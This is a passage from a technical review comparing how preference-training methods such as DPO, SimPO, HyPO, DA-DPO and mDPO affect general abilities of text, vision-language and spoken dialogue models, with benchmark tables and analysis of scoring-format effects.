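After Meng and colleagues released their Llama-3 models, users complained of lower GSM8K and MMLU scores. The researchers then repeated SimPO training at several learning rates, and did the same with Google's Gemma-2-9B-it. The AlpacaEval column gives win rates corrected for length, and the other two give test scores obtained with no solved examples in the prompt.

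| Model | Learning rate | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | Before training | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| | 10 × 10⁻⁷ | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | Before training | 51.1 | 87.4 | 72.7 |
| | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 71.7 | 88.3 | 72.2 |
| | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 72.4 | 88.0 | 72.2 |
| | 10 × 10⁻⁷ | 71.0 | 87.4 | 71.5 |

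Halving the highest learning rate reduced Llama-3's drop in GSM8K score from 21.1 points to 1.5 and kept two thirds of the gain in win rate. Most of the drop appeared between the two highest of the three rates tested. Gemma's score barely fell at any of them. Meng and colleagues suspect an underlying difference between the two models but did not identify it.

They also added an SFT term to SimPO on Llama-3 Instruct at the highest learning rate. This raised the GSM8K score, measured with five solved examples in the prompt, from 55.7 to 64.1, compared with 68.7 before training, but cut the AlpacaEval win rate from 53.7% to 41.4%. Lowering the learning rate worked better here. It gave a higher win rate (44.6%) and removed over 90% of the mathematics loss on a separate test, compared with about 65% for the SFT term.

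The measured loss also depended on the test format. The fully trained Llama-3 model lost 6.8 points on MMLU without solved examples, but what appears to be the same model lost only 0.6 with five examples. Solved examples may help a model answer in the expected form, as they did for InstructGPT on the DROP reading test.

### The opposite result from the same recipe

In October 2026, Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, repeated the SFT version of this recipe with Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. Their own method adjusts $\beta$ during training so that DPO's gradient weight, $\sigma(-\beta m)$, does not shrink too far as the preference margin $m$ grows. It keeps $\beta m$ near a target $z^*$ by multiplying $\beta$ at each step by

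$$\exp\big[-\eta(\beta m - z^*)\big]$$

where $\eta$ sets the speed of correction. With a target of 0.4, $\eta = 0.1$ and a current $\beta m$ of 0.6, $\beta$ falls by about 2%. The method raised Llama-3's AlpacaEval win rate to 22.7%, compared with 19.2% for DPO.

Ordinary DPO raised Llama-3's GSM8K score from 49.20 to 54.97, whereas Meng and colleagues had found a fall of almost 8 points. On Qwen3-8B it raised the score from 82.18 to 84.46. LSC-DPO scored within about a point of DPO on both models, so its extra control over $\beta$, which improved chat, had no clear effect on mathematics.

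The ranking of the objectives also nearly reversed. On Llama-3, IPO had lost 24 points in the earlier table but now gained 5. ORPO, the best objective in that table, lost 5 points on Llama-3 and 15 on Qwen3. An SFT term on UltraFeedback's chosen answers therefore does not reliably protect mathematics scores. It trains the model to imitate other models' text, which may not resemble how the model itself solves mathematics problems.

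A third set of results falls between these two. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same four kinds of starting model as Meng and colleagues. The table compares GSM8K scores from the three papers.

| Starting model | Stage | Meng and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues | Qu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B SFT | Before | 46.3 | 50.3 | 49.2 |
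| | DPO | 38.7 | 54.7 | 55.0 |
| | SimPO | 31.5 | 50.4 | 52.5 |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | Before | 68.7 | 74.8 | – |
| | DPO | 49.8 | 73.5 | – |
| | SimPO | 50.7 | 71.3 | – |
| Mistral-7B SFT | Before | 28.1 | 34.6 | – |
| | DPO | 21.8 | 31.5 | – |
| | SimPO | 22.2 | 35.0 | – |

The papers' scoring differed on HellaSwag as well as GSM8K. Meng and colleagues reported a HellaSwag score of 81.4 for the Llama-3 SFT model before preference training, while Yuan and colleagues reported 61.4 for a model trained with the same recipe. The models are so similar that the 20-point gap almost certainly comes from the scoring rule.

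Scoring may also explain the change of sign on GSM8K. Qu and colleagues tested the models that Meng and colleagues had released and reported "highly similar results", but did not list the scores. If this means that the released DPO model also gained on GSM8K, the same weights show a loss in one evaluation and a gain in another. Meng and colleagues had suggested that the cause might be a mismatch in the chat template, the markers that separate a user's turn from the model's. A chat model tested without its usual markers may answer in an unexpected form.

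Chat scores also depend on the evaluation. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, Meng and colleagues reported that DPO raised the Llama-3 SFT model's win rate from 3.3% to 15.9%. When Qu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the judge, the SFT model scored 26.4% and the released DPO model scored 16.3%.

*RoadMapper* (2026) reports a smaller loss on a larger model. DPO lowered Qwen3-32B's GSM8K score from 79.83 to 78.11, a difference of about 23 questions out of 1,319, which could be chance. The starting score is also lower than that of Qu and colleagues' Qwen3-8B, a model a quarter of the size. A larger model of the same generation is unlikely to be worse at school mathematics, so the answer format or test settings probably lowered its score.

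### HyPO and the average that hides a loss

Yuan and colleagues wanted to correct a weakness in DPO they call premature satisfaction. Suppose the reference model's log-probability for the rejected answer is 3 higher than for the chosen one, and training has reduced this gap to 1. The trained model still ranks the pair wrongly, but its preference margin relative to the reference model is already 2, so with $\beta = 1$, DPO's gradient weight has fallen to 0.12.

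HyPO ignores the reference model's preference whenever it favours the rejected answer. In the example, this raises the weight about sixfold, to 0.73. HyPO therefore trains hardest on pairs where the reference model's preference contradicts the labels. The full recipe also uses a model trained with SimPO as the reference and adds a required margin of 10.

HyPO had the best win rates in the main comparison. Yuan and colleagues conclude that it adds no further "alignment tax", which is true of the benchmark average, since that rose on all four models. But GSM8K fell on all four, by 0.6 to 4.5 points. On Llama-3 Instruct it dropped from 74.8 to 70.3, while TruthfulQA rose from 36.1 to 45.3. Plain DPO kept a higher GSM8K score than HyPO on three of the four models, as we might expect given that HyPO is designed to weaken the tie to the reference model.

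They also tested DPO with an SFT retention term, trying weights of 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. They stopped at 0.5 because at that weight the two losses were about equal at the start of training. A weight of 0.03 gave the best AlpacaEval result, raising the length-corrected win rate from 24.3% to 26.1%. The paper gives no GSM8K scores for this sweep, so it does not show whether 0.03 is enough to protect mathematics. Choosing the weight by win rate alone favours small values if larger ones limit the intended change, as the SFT term did in SimPO.

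### Several passes over the data

Most of these runs used one epoch, a single pass over the pairs. In *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, Najafi and Fyshe (2025) trained models of 135 million to 8 billion parameters for five epochs, with $\beta$ set to 0.01, 0.05 or 0.5. They measured average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and MathQA but not GSM8K.

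Their method, MMPO, was much less sensitive to $\beta$ than DPO, and the loss in their published code shows why. It has two terms:

$$-\log\big(e^{s_w} + e^{s_l}\big) - \log \sigma(s_w - s_l)$$

Each score $s$ is an answer's log-probability under the trained model plus a fixed number computed from the reference model. Since $\sigma(s_w - s_l) = e^{s_w}/(e^{s_w} + e^{s_l})$, the rejected answer cancels out and the sum simplifies to $-s_w$. $\beta$ affects only the fixed number. MMPO as coded is therefore ordinary SFT on the chosen answers, although Najafi and Fyshe present it as preference optimisation.

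The experiment is a useful comparison of imitation with DPO. Najafi and Fyshe say that MMPO better preserves general abilities, but this depends on the model and on when training stops. On the 8B model, the best accuracy during training was 59.2% for DPO and 56.4% for MMPO. At each method's highest win rate, DPO was still more accurate, at 57.4% compared with 54.8%. But with $\beta = 0.01$, DPO had lost more accuracy than MMPO after three epochs, even with a learning rate ten times smaller.

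Long training could also damage the behaviour that the preference pairs were meant to improve. On a 1B Llama model with $\beta = 0.01$, DPO's win rate against the starting model fell from 44.7% to 11.8% over the five epochs. With $\beta = 0.05$, it reached 51.4% late in training. Yet when Najafi and Fyshe tuned $\beta$ by accuracy on held-out pairs, they selected 0.01 for every model. Ranking accuracy also failed to reveal the damage in the runs that collapsed into repeated tokens.

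SimPO did worse than DPO throughout their experiments, but they used values of $\beta$ no higher than 0.5. Meng and colleagues recommend 2 to 2.5, so this is not a close replication.

### Twenty variants of DPO

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compares 20 objectives, including plain DPO, by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with the same code and data and five random seeds per objective. After correction for multiple comparisons, no objective scored significantly higher than DPO on GSM8K, and only SimPO scored significantly lower, by 11.5 points.

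The preference pairs came from the model's own attempts at GSM8K's training problems, so these results show how well each objective teaches mathematics rather than how well it preserves the model's existing ability.

These results are also weaker evidence of equality than "none of 20" suggests. DPO averaged 49.8%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points between seeds, and ORPO averaged 53.9%. With five runs each, that 4-point difference did not meet the strict significance threshold, but it could still be real. SimPO's result may reflect its settings more than its design. The listed configuration has $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$. If that $\beta$ applied to SimPO too, the target lead in log-probability per token was 5, compared with 0.5 under the settings that Meng and colleagues used for Llama-3 SFT.

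The off-target results come from three multiple-choice tests of science and commonsense. The trained 1.5B models' averages on these tests differed by 0.47 points, and all were within 0.29 points of the starting model's 59.30. At 7B, the spread was 0.71 points. These results are too limited to support Li's conclusion that the choice of algorithm is irrelevant outside the training distribution, because the tests needed no written solutions and the training was short and narrow. In the runs by Meng and colleagues, where GSM8K was off-target, one model's GSM8K scores after training differed by 27 points across algorithms.

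Li's 7B models give the best evidence of how answer format affects scores. Strict scoring of GSM8K requires the final answer in a set form, while flexible scoring accepts a number found elsewhere in the text. The SimPO model scored 85.8% under strict scoring and about 80.9% under flexible scoring, while the SFT model scored 76.4% and about 80.3%. Almost the whole gap under strict scoring therefore came from how the models presented their answers. The untrained 3B model scored 10.7% under one rule and 62.9% under the other.

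Li also found that a standard PyTorch component for distributing data ignored the seed, so supposedly independent runs were identical. Li fixed the bug and repeated some of the smaller runs, but the 7B results show exactly zero variation across seeds, so they amount to one run per objective.

### Beta does not work like a simple dial

In theory, a larger $\beta$ protects other abilities but changes chat performance less. Qu and colleagues saw the predicted effect on chat in their LSC-DPO experiments. When they raised $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.8 in ordinary DPO, Llama-3's AlpacaEval win rate fell from 19.2% to 6.6%, which was no improvement over the SFT model's 6.8%.

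Larger values of $\beta$ do not reliably preserve more ability. Kim and colleagues found that they generally did, but *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026), which tested logic tasks across a range of $\beta$, found that Mistral-7B's performance changed direction as $\beta$ increased. A developer who tests only two values could therefore misjudge the values in between. In one model family in that paper, larger preference margins also went with worse reasoning, so choosing the run with the largest margin would tend to select a model that reasons worse.

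### What explains the conflicting signs

The evidence is strongest for learning rate. Meng and colleagues varied it while keeping the starting model, pairs and objective the same, and GSM8K scores differed by 20 points, far more than the variation of at most about 2 points that Li measured between seeds. Learning rate accounts for large losses on Llama-3 Instruct, but the experiment used one run per setting, and no one has shown that the same threshold applies to other models.

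A difference in scoring fits the opposite results on the Llama-3 SFT model better than a difference in learning rate does, especially if the released models did gain points when Qu and colleagues tested them. Qu and colleagues trained DPO at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, well inside the range that Meng and colleagues searched. Li isolated the effect of answer format by scoring the same models in two ways, but nobody has published such a comparison for the disputed Llama-3 models. Testing the released models with and without their chat template, under both strict and flexible scoring, would require no new training and could settle much of the disagreement.

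The starting model probably matters too, since Gemma kept its mathematics scores at a learning rate that badly lowered Llama-3's. But each model trained on its own answers, so differences in the preference pairs may also have contributed. Najafi and Fyshe's runs show an effect of the number of epochs, but only on multiple-choice tests. Seed variation could explain a change like the 1.7 points in *RoadMapper*, but not a swing from −8 to +6.

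No experiment here uses several seeds to compare how many different objectives affect mathematics when training doesn't target it, with each objective tuned to the same gain in chat quality. If the gains differ, an objective can look safe just because it changed the model less.

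## LLaVA models trained to hallucinate less and their general visual abilities

Vision-language models sometimes hallucinate, describing things that are not in the picture, such as a cup on an empty table. Researchers often train models on preference pairs to reduce this. *DA-DPO* (Qiu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) found that this training can lower scores on general visual tests. After DPO, one model hallucinated less, but its accuracy on GQA, a test of visual reasoning, fell from 62.0% to 45.3%.

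### From a picture to a preference pair

LLaVA is a family of open vision-language models, each with three main parts. In LLaVA-v1.5, the vision encoder divides the picture into a grid of 24 by 24 patches and turns each patch into a vector. This encoder comes from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. A two-layer network called the adapter converts the 576 vectors into the form the language model uses for tokens. The language model, Vicuna, then takes the converted vectors and the question as input and generates an answer.

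DPO treats the picture $I$ as part of the prompt, so the loss is the same as for text except that the probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is $\pi(y \mid I, x)$. The chosen answer should describe only what is visible. For a photo of a dog on a bare sofa, the chosen answer might be "A dog is lying on a sofa", and the rejected answer might add "next to a red cushion".

Some teams pay people to correct a model's captions, and others use a stronger model to rate several answers. The main DA-DPO experiments used BPO, a set of 180,000 pairs with automatically generated rejected answers. A model produced some of these by guessing from a degraded picture, and a language model produced the rest by inserting errors into good answers.

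### What DPO on 180,000 pairs changed

The table shows results for three LLaVA models. Object HalBench measures the percentage of image descriptions that mention at least one absent object, so lower is better. SEED-Bench has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, and LLaVA-Bench uses GPT-4 to grade responses to 60 open-ended tasks.

| Model | Training | Object HalBench | GQA | SEED-Bench | LLaVA-Bench |
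|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Before | 54.7 | 62.0 | 66.1 | 63.8 |
| | DPO | 43.3 | 45.3 | 57.8 | 70.5 |
| | DA-DPO | 39.7 | 59.8 | 64.8 | 75.4 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | Before | 56.3 | 63.0 | 67.5 | 71.2 |
| | DPO | 39.0 | 60.9 | 53.5 | 74.1 |
| | DA-DPO | 37.0 | 61.5 | 61.4 | 74.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Before | 41.3 | 59.6 | 75.8 | 80.0 |
| | DPO | 34.3 | 55.0 | 73.7 | 72.9 |
| | DA-DPO | 28.0 | 59.2 | 75.6 | 73.7 |

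DPO lowered the 7B model's score by 16.7 points on GQA and 8.3 on SEED-Bench. The 13B model lost only 2.1 points on GQA but 14.0 on SEED-Bench. LLaVA-OneVision, a newer model, lost 4.6 points on GQA and 2.1 on SEED-Bench. It also lost 7.1 points on LLaVA-Bench, where the two older models improved.

The reduction in hallucination also depended on the test. On AMBER, another hallucination benchmark, the share of the 13B model's captions with a hallucination rose from 33.9% to 45.7% after DPO. The captions also mentioned more of the objects in the picture, 61.9% compared with 52.4% before. Longer captions would explain both increases.

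Qiu and colleagues tested the 7B DPO model in the table using weights released by the BPO team. They compared this model, which used a $\beta$ of 0.1, with their own DA-DPO model, which used 0.2.

With only 10,000 pairs, the losses were much smaller. On pairs from VLFeedback, which GPT-4V rated, DPO lowered the 7B model's GQA score to 59.8 and its SEED-Bench score to 63.5. On human-labelled pairs from LLaVA-RLHF, the scores were 60.7 and 64.5. But these runs also did less to reduce hallucination. The Object HalBench rate fell to 49.0 with VLFeedback and rose to 58.3 with LLaVA-RLHF. The pairs differed in source as well as number, so the comparison doesn't show that a smaller sample of BPO would have caused smaller losses.

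### The case against easy pairs

Qiu and colleagues blame overfitting to easy pairs, in which the rejected answer is obviously wrong. They held out 10% of the BPO pairs, sorted them into four groups by estimated difficulty, and tracked the reward implied by DPO, $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, during training. The reward stayed higher on the easier groups, and the gap between the easiest and hardest was larger with DPO than with DA-DPO.

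This shows that the model learned easy pairs faster. That isn't over-fitting in the usual sense, where results on held-out data get worse, and the finding doesn't connect the easy pairs to the fall on GQA.

Qiu and colleagues also trained separate models on each quarter of the data. When CLIP ranked the pairs by difficulty, training on the hardest quarter lowered the Object HalBench rate to 41.3, while training on the easiest lowered it only to 52.7. When a vision-language model ranked them, there was no clear trend. They report only hallucination tests for these models, so the experiment does not show whether easy pairs do more damage to general abilities.

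### A separate beta for each pair

DA-DPO estimates how easy each pair is and adjusts $\beta$ accordingly:

1. CLIP turns the picture and both answers into vectors and measures how closely each answer matches the picture. The CLIP gap is the chosen answer's similarity minus the rejected answer's.
2. LLaVA-v1.5-7B computes the log-probability of each answer given the picture and question. The LLaVA gap is the chosen answer's log-probability minus the rejected answer's.
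3. A normal distribution with the dataset's mean and standard deviation converts each gap into a number between 0 and 1. An average gap becomes 0.5, and a gap one standard deviation above average becomes 0.84.
4. A weighted average of the two numbers, plus 1, gives the pair's multiplier, $\hat\beta$.

For BPO the formula is

$$\hat\beta = 1 + 0.53\,\hat c + 0.47\,\hat g, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\hat\beta\,\beta\, m)$$

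where $\hat c$ and $\hat g$ are the converted CLIP and LLaVA gaps and $m$ is the usual preference margin. The weights depend on how often each model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one. CLIP was better at judging captions, and LLaVA was better at judging answers to questions. Scoring all 180,000 pairs took about 41 GPU-hours.

The multiplier is close to 1 for the hardest pairs and 2 for the easiest, so with $\beta = 0.2$ the effective $\beta$ ranges from 0.2 to 0.4. The next table shows the factor that scales each pair's gradient, $\hat\beta\beta\,\sigma(-\hat\beta\beta m)$.

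| Preference margin | Hardest pair | Easiest pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| 5 | 0.054 | 0.048 |
| 10 | 0.024 | 0.007 |

DA-DPO at first pushes twice as hard on easy pairs, although Qiu and colleagues describe it as down-weighting them. The push on these pairs becomes the weaker one only after the margin passes about 4.4. The method mainly stops the model from widening the margin on easy pairs long after it has learned them.

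### How much DA-DPO restored

DA-DPO recovered most of the 7B model's losses on GQA and SEED-Bench, and nearly all of LLaVA-OneVision's losses. The 13B model regained 7.9 of the 14.0 points it had lost on SEED-Bench. Other losses remained. The 7B model's score on the perception part of MME, a test of yes-or-no questions, fell from 1,511 to 1,409 with DPO and to 1,407 with DA-DPO.

On the 7B model, the difficulty scores probably account for little of the recovery on GQA. Qiu and colleagues also varied $\beta$ for both methods, and most of the GQA loss disappears when DPO uses a $\beta$ of 0.2 or more. The DPO scores at a $\beta$ of 0.1 come from the released weights.

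| $\beta$ | GQA, DPO | GQA, DA-DPO | SEED-Bench, DPO | SEED-Bench, DA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45.3 | 58.6 | 57.7 | 64.2 |
| 0.2 | 58.5 | 59.8 | 47.9 | 64.8 |
| 0.3 | 56.8 | 56.4 | 54.7 | 58.4 |
| 0.4 | 58.9 | 58.4 | 55.4 | 62.2 |

DA-DPO multiplies $\beta$ by about 1.5 on average, so the fairest comparison for its run at $\beta = 0.2$ is DPO at $\beta = 0.3$. In that comparison, DA-DPO scored 3.0 points higher on GQA and 10.1 points higher on SEED-Bench. The GQA difference is no larger than the variation between neighbouring settings, but the SEED-Bench difference is more convincing because DA-DPO's lowest score there is above DPO's highest.

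Even that advantage depended on the models that estimated difficulty. When Qiu and colleagues used a larger CLIP model, the SEED-Bench score fell to 56.2, slightly below that of the released DPO model. When they used both the larger CLIP model and LLaVA-OneVision, it rose to 65.5. The drop to 56.2 contradicts their conclusion that the choice of models makes little difference.

A simpler remedy is to drop the easy pairs. Removing 10%, 25% or 50% of the data this way gave GQA scores of 53.4, 53.3 and 56.3, and SEED-Bench scores of 50.3, 51.1 and 52.2. These GQA scores were higher than the released DPO model's, but the SEED-Bench scores were lower. Qiu and colleagues argue that filtering discards useful variety, which DA-DPO keeps by using every pair.

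However, the filtered models look much like the team's own DPO models at higher $\beta$, so filtering may have had little effect, good or bad. If easy pairs caused most of the damage, removing so many of them should have helped more.

### Lost vision or a different way of answering?

GQA's reference answers are single words or short phrases, and its standard scoring requires an exact match, so a correct answer written as a full sentence gets no credit. A model can therefore lose many points just by writing wordier answers, as OpenAI's SFT model probably did on DROP.

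Several of the results fit this explanation. GQA and SEED-Bench scores often moved separately, whereas a model that had lost much of its visual ability should do worse on both. Among the 7B models trained with DPO on BPO, the one with the worst GQA score had the best SEED-Bench score. After training, its captions also covered 58.4% of the objects in AMBER's pictures, up from 51.0%, and its LLaVA-Bench score rose by 6.7 points.

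A smaller experiment on a different model gave similar results. After DA-DPO training on 50,000 preference pairs, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's GQA score fell from 62.5 to 56.4, but its SEED-Bench score barely changed, from 75.9 to 76.0.

Answer style is less likely to explain the losses on yes-or-no tests. The Qwen model's F1 score on POPE, which asks whether an object is in the picture, fell from 88.6 to 80.6. The LLaVA models' MME perception scores also fell. A model trained to avoid mentioning absent objects might answer "no" too often, which would be a loss for users even if its vision were intact.

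Most of the 16.7-point GQA drop therefore probably comes from the form of the answers, though this is inferred from the pattern of scores. Qiu and colleagues do not report their GQA scoring rule, the length of the answers or any sample answers from the test, and their examples are all image captions. Someone could settle the question by testing the released weights on GQA with format-aware scoring, which a later study of Qwen3.5-4B used on structured tasks.

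### Training that ignores the picture

A model can also learn to prefer the chosen answers without using the images. In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small vision-language model, on 10,000 preference pairs, once with the images and once without. The two versions scored about the same on MMHalBench, a set of 96 questions about images.

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PEA-DPO*, offer a useful way to see how this can happen. They split the model's preference for the chosen answer into two parts:

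$$\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid I,x)}{\pi(y_l \mid I,x)} = \underbrace{\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)}}_{\text{text alone}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid I,x)}{\pi(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid I,x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)}}_{\text{effect of the picture}}$$

Suppose that, for the dog on the sofa, the text part is 0 and the picture part is 2. Training that adds 3 to either part brings the total to 5 and gives the same DPO loss. If the picture part increases, the model has learned to check the picture for a cushion. But an increase in the text part may mean it has learned only that good captions rarely mention cushions, which could make it worse at other visual questions.

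The remedy in *mDPO* is to add pairs in which only the picture differs. The model sees the chosen answer with the original picture $I$ and with a damaged one $I'$, usually a small random crop, and the added loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid I,x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid I',x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid I',x)}\right)$$

Both terms contain the same answer, so its wording alone cannot lower the loss. Another term, $-\log\sigma(\beta d_w)$, discourages likelihood displacement by rewarding a rise in the chosen answer's log-probability, $d_w$.

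On LLaVA-v1.5-7B, DPO reduced the hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 54.7 to 49.0, and mDPO reduced it to 35.7. On Bunny, DPO left the rate almost unchanged (43.0 before and 44.3 after), while mDPO reduced it to 27.0. Bunny's rate was 40.3 when mDPO was used without the picture pairs and 34.3 when it was used without the term that counters likelihood displacement, so the picture pairs accounted for most of the reduction. On MMHalBench, about half of mDPO's advantage over DPO came from 12 questions that contain a false statement about the picture.

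Wang and colleagues tested only hallucination, so they do not show whether mDPO preserves general abilities. Seven of the eight hallucination scores for their LLaVA DPO model match those of the VLFeedback DPO model in *DA-DPO*, so the two may be the same model. If so, plain DPO lowered its GQA score by about 2 points, but neither paper gives a GQA score for mDPO.

Two later papers include some retention tests of their methods. *CHiP* (Fu, Huangfu and colleagues, 2025) made the damaged picture by adding noise and gave extra weight to the parts of an answer that differed between the chosen and rejected versions. Feng and colleagues made 30 copies of each picture, masked a random 9% of each copy and kept the copy with the lowest CLIP similarity to the original. Their loss also stops widening a pair's margin once it is large enough, which limits further training on easy pairs.

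| Method and model | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHiP, LLaVA-1.6-7B | MMMU test (college-level questions) | 31.7 | 32.1 |
| | MMBench, English (multiple choice) | 67.4 | 66.6 |
| | ScienceQA | 70.1 | 70.2 |
| | LLaVA-Bench | 74.9 | 76.2 |
| PEA-DPO, LLaVA-v1.5-7B | MMMU test | 35.3 | 33.4 |
| | MMStar (multiple choice) | 30.3 | 32.8 |
| | AI2D (diagrams) | 49.1 | 51.9 |
| | LLaVA-Bench | 82.3 | 86.5 |

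CHiP cut the hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 14.1 to 4.9 with very little change in general abilities. PEA-DPO cut it from 53.6 to 4.3 and improved on three of the four general tests. Its MMMU score fell by 1.9 points. Feng and colleagues call this performance comparable, but the test has 10,500 questions, so the fall amounts to about 200 questions and is unlikely to be chance. The model also became more cautious, mentioning 46.7% of the objects in AMBER's pictures instead of 51.0%.

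Neither paper reports general scores for a model trained with plain DPO on the same data. The picture pairs may have protected these abilities, but the training may also have been too mild to harm them. Fu and colleagues used only 5,000 pairs, with a $\beta$ of 0.5.

### Video models that kept their scores

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Wang, Li and colleagues (September 2026) did include plain DPO in retention tests of video models. They wanted the models' captions to say correctly which person moved which arm or leg. Experts checked the chosen captions. To make the rejected captions, software or a language model changed the descriptions of movements in one shot, for example by swapping "left" and "right". Their method, GM-DPO, requires a larger margin for worse errors and gives those errors more weight in the loss.

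They trained three models on 125,000 pairs, with three random seeds for each method. Video-MME tests video understanding with multiple-choice questions. In Video-ChatGPT, a language model grades open-ended answers from 1 to 5. The POPE column gives accuracy.

| Model | Training | Video-MME | POPE | Video-ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Before | 59.4 | 87.4 | 2.45 |
| | DPO | 60.1 | 87.4 | 2.50 |
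| | GM-DPO | 60.6 | 87.6 | 2.51 |
| Qwen3-8B | Before | 61.7 | 89.3 | 2.73 |
| | DPO | 62.4 | 89.4 | 2.70 |
| | GM-DPO | 62.7 | 89.4 | 2.75 |
| LLaVA-2-8B | Before | 64.7 | 88.5 | 2.47 |
| | DPO | 64.7 | 88.8 | 2.51 |
| | GM-DPO | 65.4 | 89.0 | 2.57 |

None of these results resemble the losses on BPO. The team also tried IPO, SimPO and a version of DPO that allows for wrong labels. The largest drop in any overall score was 0.09 on the five-point Video-ChatGPT scale, for SimPO on Qwen3-8B.

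The reason may be the SFT retention term, which every preference run included with a weight of 1. The study has no run without it, so its effect is unknown. The pairs were also hard in *DA-DPO*'s sense, since the two captions differed only in a few details. None of the three tests requires an exact short answer, so a change in style like the one suspected on GQA could have gone unnoticed.

### Preference pairs that restored text ability

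Preference training can also restore abilities lost in earlier training. Vicuna-13B became worse at following text instructions when it was trained to interpret images, which produced LLaVA-v1.5-13B. Li, Lin and Pei (2024) found in *Multi-modal Preference Alignment Remedies Degradation of Visual Instruction Tuning on Language Models* that DPO on about 5,000 questions about images made LLaVA better at following text instructions than Vicuna had been.

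Half of the questions were about scientific graphs, and the rest came from a set designed to discourage hallucination. LLaVA wrote four answers to each question, so the preference pairs were on-policy. Google's Gemini rated the answers for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. The highest-rated answer became the chosen one, and the rejected answer had to score at least 2 points lower.

Li and colleagues also trained copies of LLaVA on the same questions without preference pairs, using either Gemini's answers or the best of LLaVA's four answers. MT-Bench and AlpacaEval test responses to text instructions, and MM-Vet tests answers to open-ended questions about pictures.

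| Model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | MM-Vet | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 6.57 | 81.4 | – | – |
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | 5.99 | 79.3 | 36.3 | 67.4 |
| SFT on Gemini's answers | 5.01 | 50.2 | 36.5 | 65.4 |
| SFT on LLaVA's best answers | 6.22 | 74.9 | 38.0 | 67.6 |
| DPO | 6.73 | 86.4 | 41.2 | 66.8 |

Training the model to imitate Gemini made it much worse at text tasks, and training it to imitate its own best answers had mixed results. DPO raised both text scores above Vicuna's, although none of the training questions was text-only. The MMBench score fell by only 0.6 points, compared with 7.3 for LLaVA-RLHF, an earlier model trained with reinforcement learning.

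The text skills were probably still in the weights. Training on visual questions with brief answers may have made LLaVA too terse, and preferences for helpful answers could have reversed that. GPT-4 graded both text tests, and neither score corrects for length, so fuller answers may account for part of the gain. The same shift toward fuller answers would raise scores on LLaVA-Bench and lower them on GQA, which is the pattern seen in the 7B model trained on BPO.

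The subject of the preference pairs may also matter. *Instruction-Oriented Preference Alignment for Enhancing Multi-Modal Comprehension Capability of MLLMs* (2025) argues that most visual preference data focuses on hallucination, and reports general improvements from pairs built on more varied instructions.

To check Gemini's ratings, Li and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected answers in some pairs. The MT-Bench score fell from 6.73 to 6.35 with a quarter of the pairs swapped, to 6.26 with half, and to 5.99 with three quarters. They take the decline as evidence that the ratings were good. But with half of the pairs swapped, the labels contain no information about which answer is better, and the model still scored 0.27 above LLaVA. About a third of the original gain may therefore have come from something other than the preferences, or from chance, since they ran each benchmark only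 once.

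## Spoken dialogue models: limiting preference training to text tokens

A spoken dialogue model takes speech as input and responds in speech. The same weights produce both the words and the voice, so preference training on the words can damage the voice. In *WavAlign*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained one such model with DPO on whole spoken answers, and its score for expressive speech fell from 2.55 to 1.22 out of 5. When they applied the loss only to the text tokens, the score was 2.56.

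### Text tokens and speech tokens

An audio tokenizer cuts a recording into short frames and replaces each frame with one or more speech tokens from a fixed list. A language model predicts these tokens much as it predicts text, and a decoder turns them back into sound. Speech needs a lot of tokens. According to *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026), ten seconds of audio takes 1,000 tokens at 12.5 frames per second and eight tokens per frame. Kimi-Audio, one of the two models in *WavAlign*, uses one token per frame, so it needs 125 for the same ten seconds.

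Many of these models also generate their answer as text while they generate speech. VITA-Audio, the other model in *WavAlign*, puts text and audio tokens in one sequence, typically four text tokens followed by ten audio tokens. Kimi-Audio generates text and speech in parallel streams.

The text tokens largely determine what the model says aloud. In *VITA-Audio*, Long, Shen and colleagues (2025) hid all of the text from their model except the word it was about to speak, and it still pronounced that word correctly. When they hid that word too, its speech was unintelligible. The speech tokens mainly encode how the text is pronounced, along with pitch, pace and emotion.

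Researchers often call the two kinds "semantic" and "acoustic", but usage varies. Chen and colleagues use "semantic" for text, while the *Kimi-Audio Technical Report* (2025) uses it for speech tokens.

### Why one label says little about the sound

The log-probability of a spoken answer is a sum over all its tokens, so the preference margin has two parts:

$$m = m_{\text{text}} + m_{\text{speech}}$$

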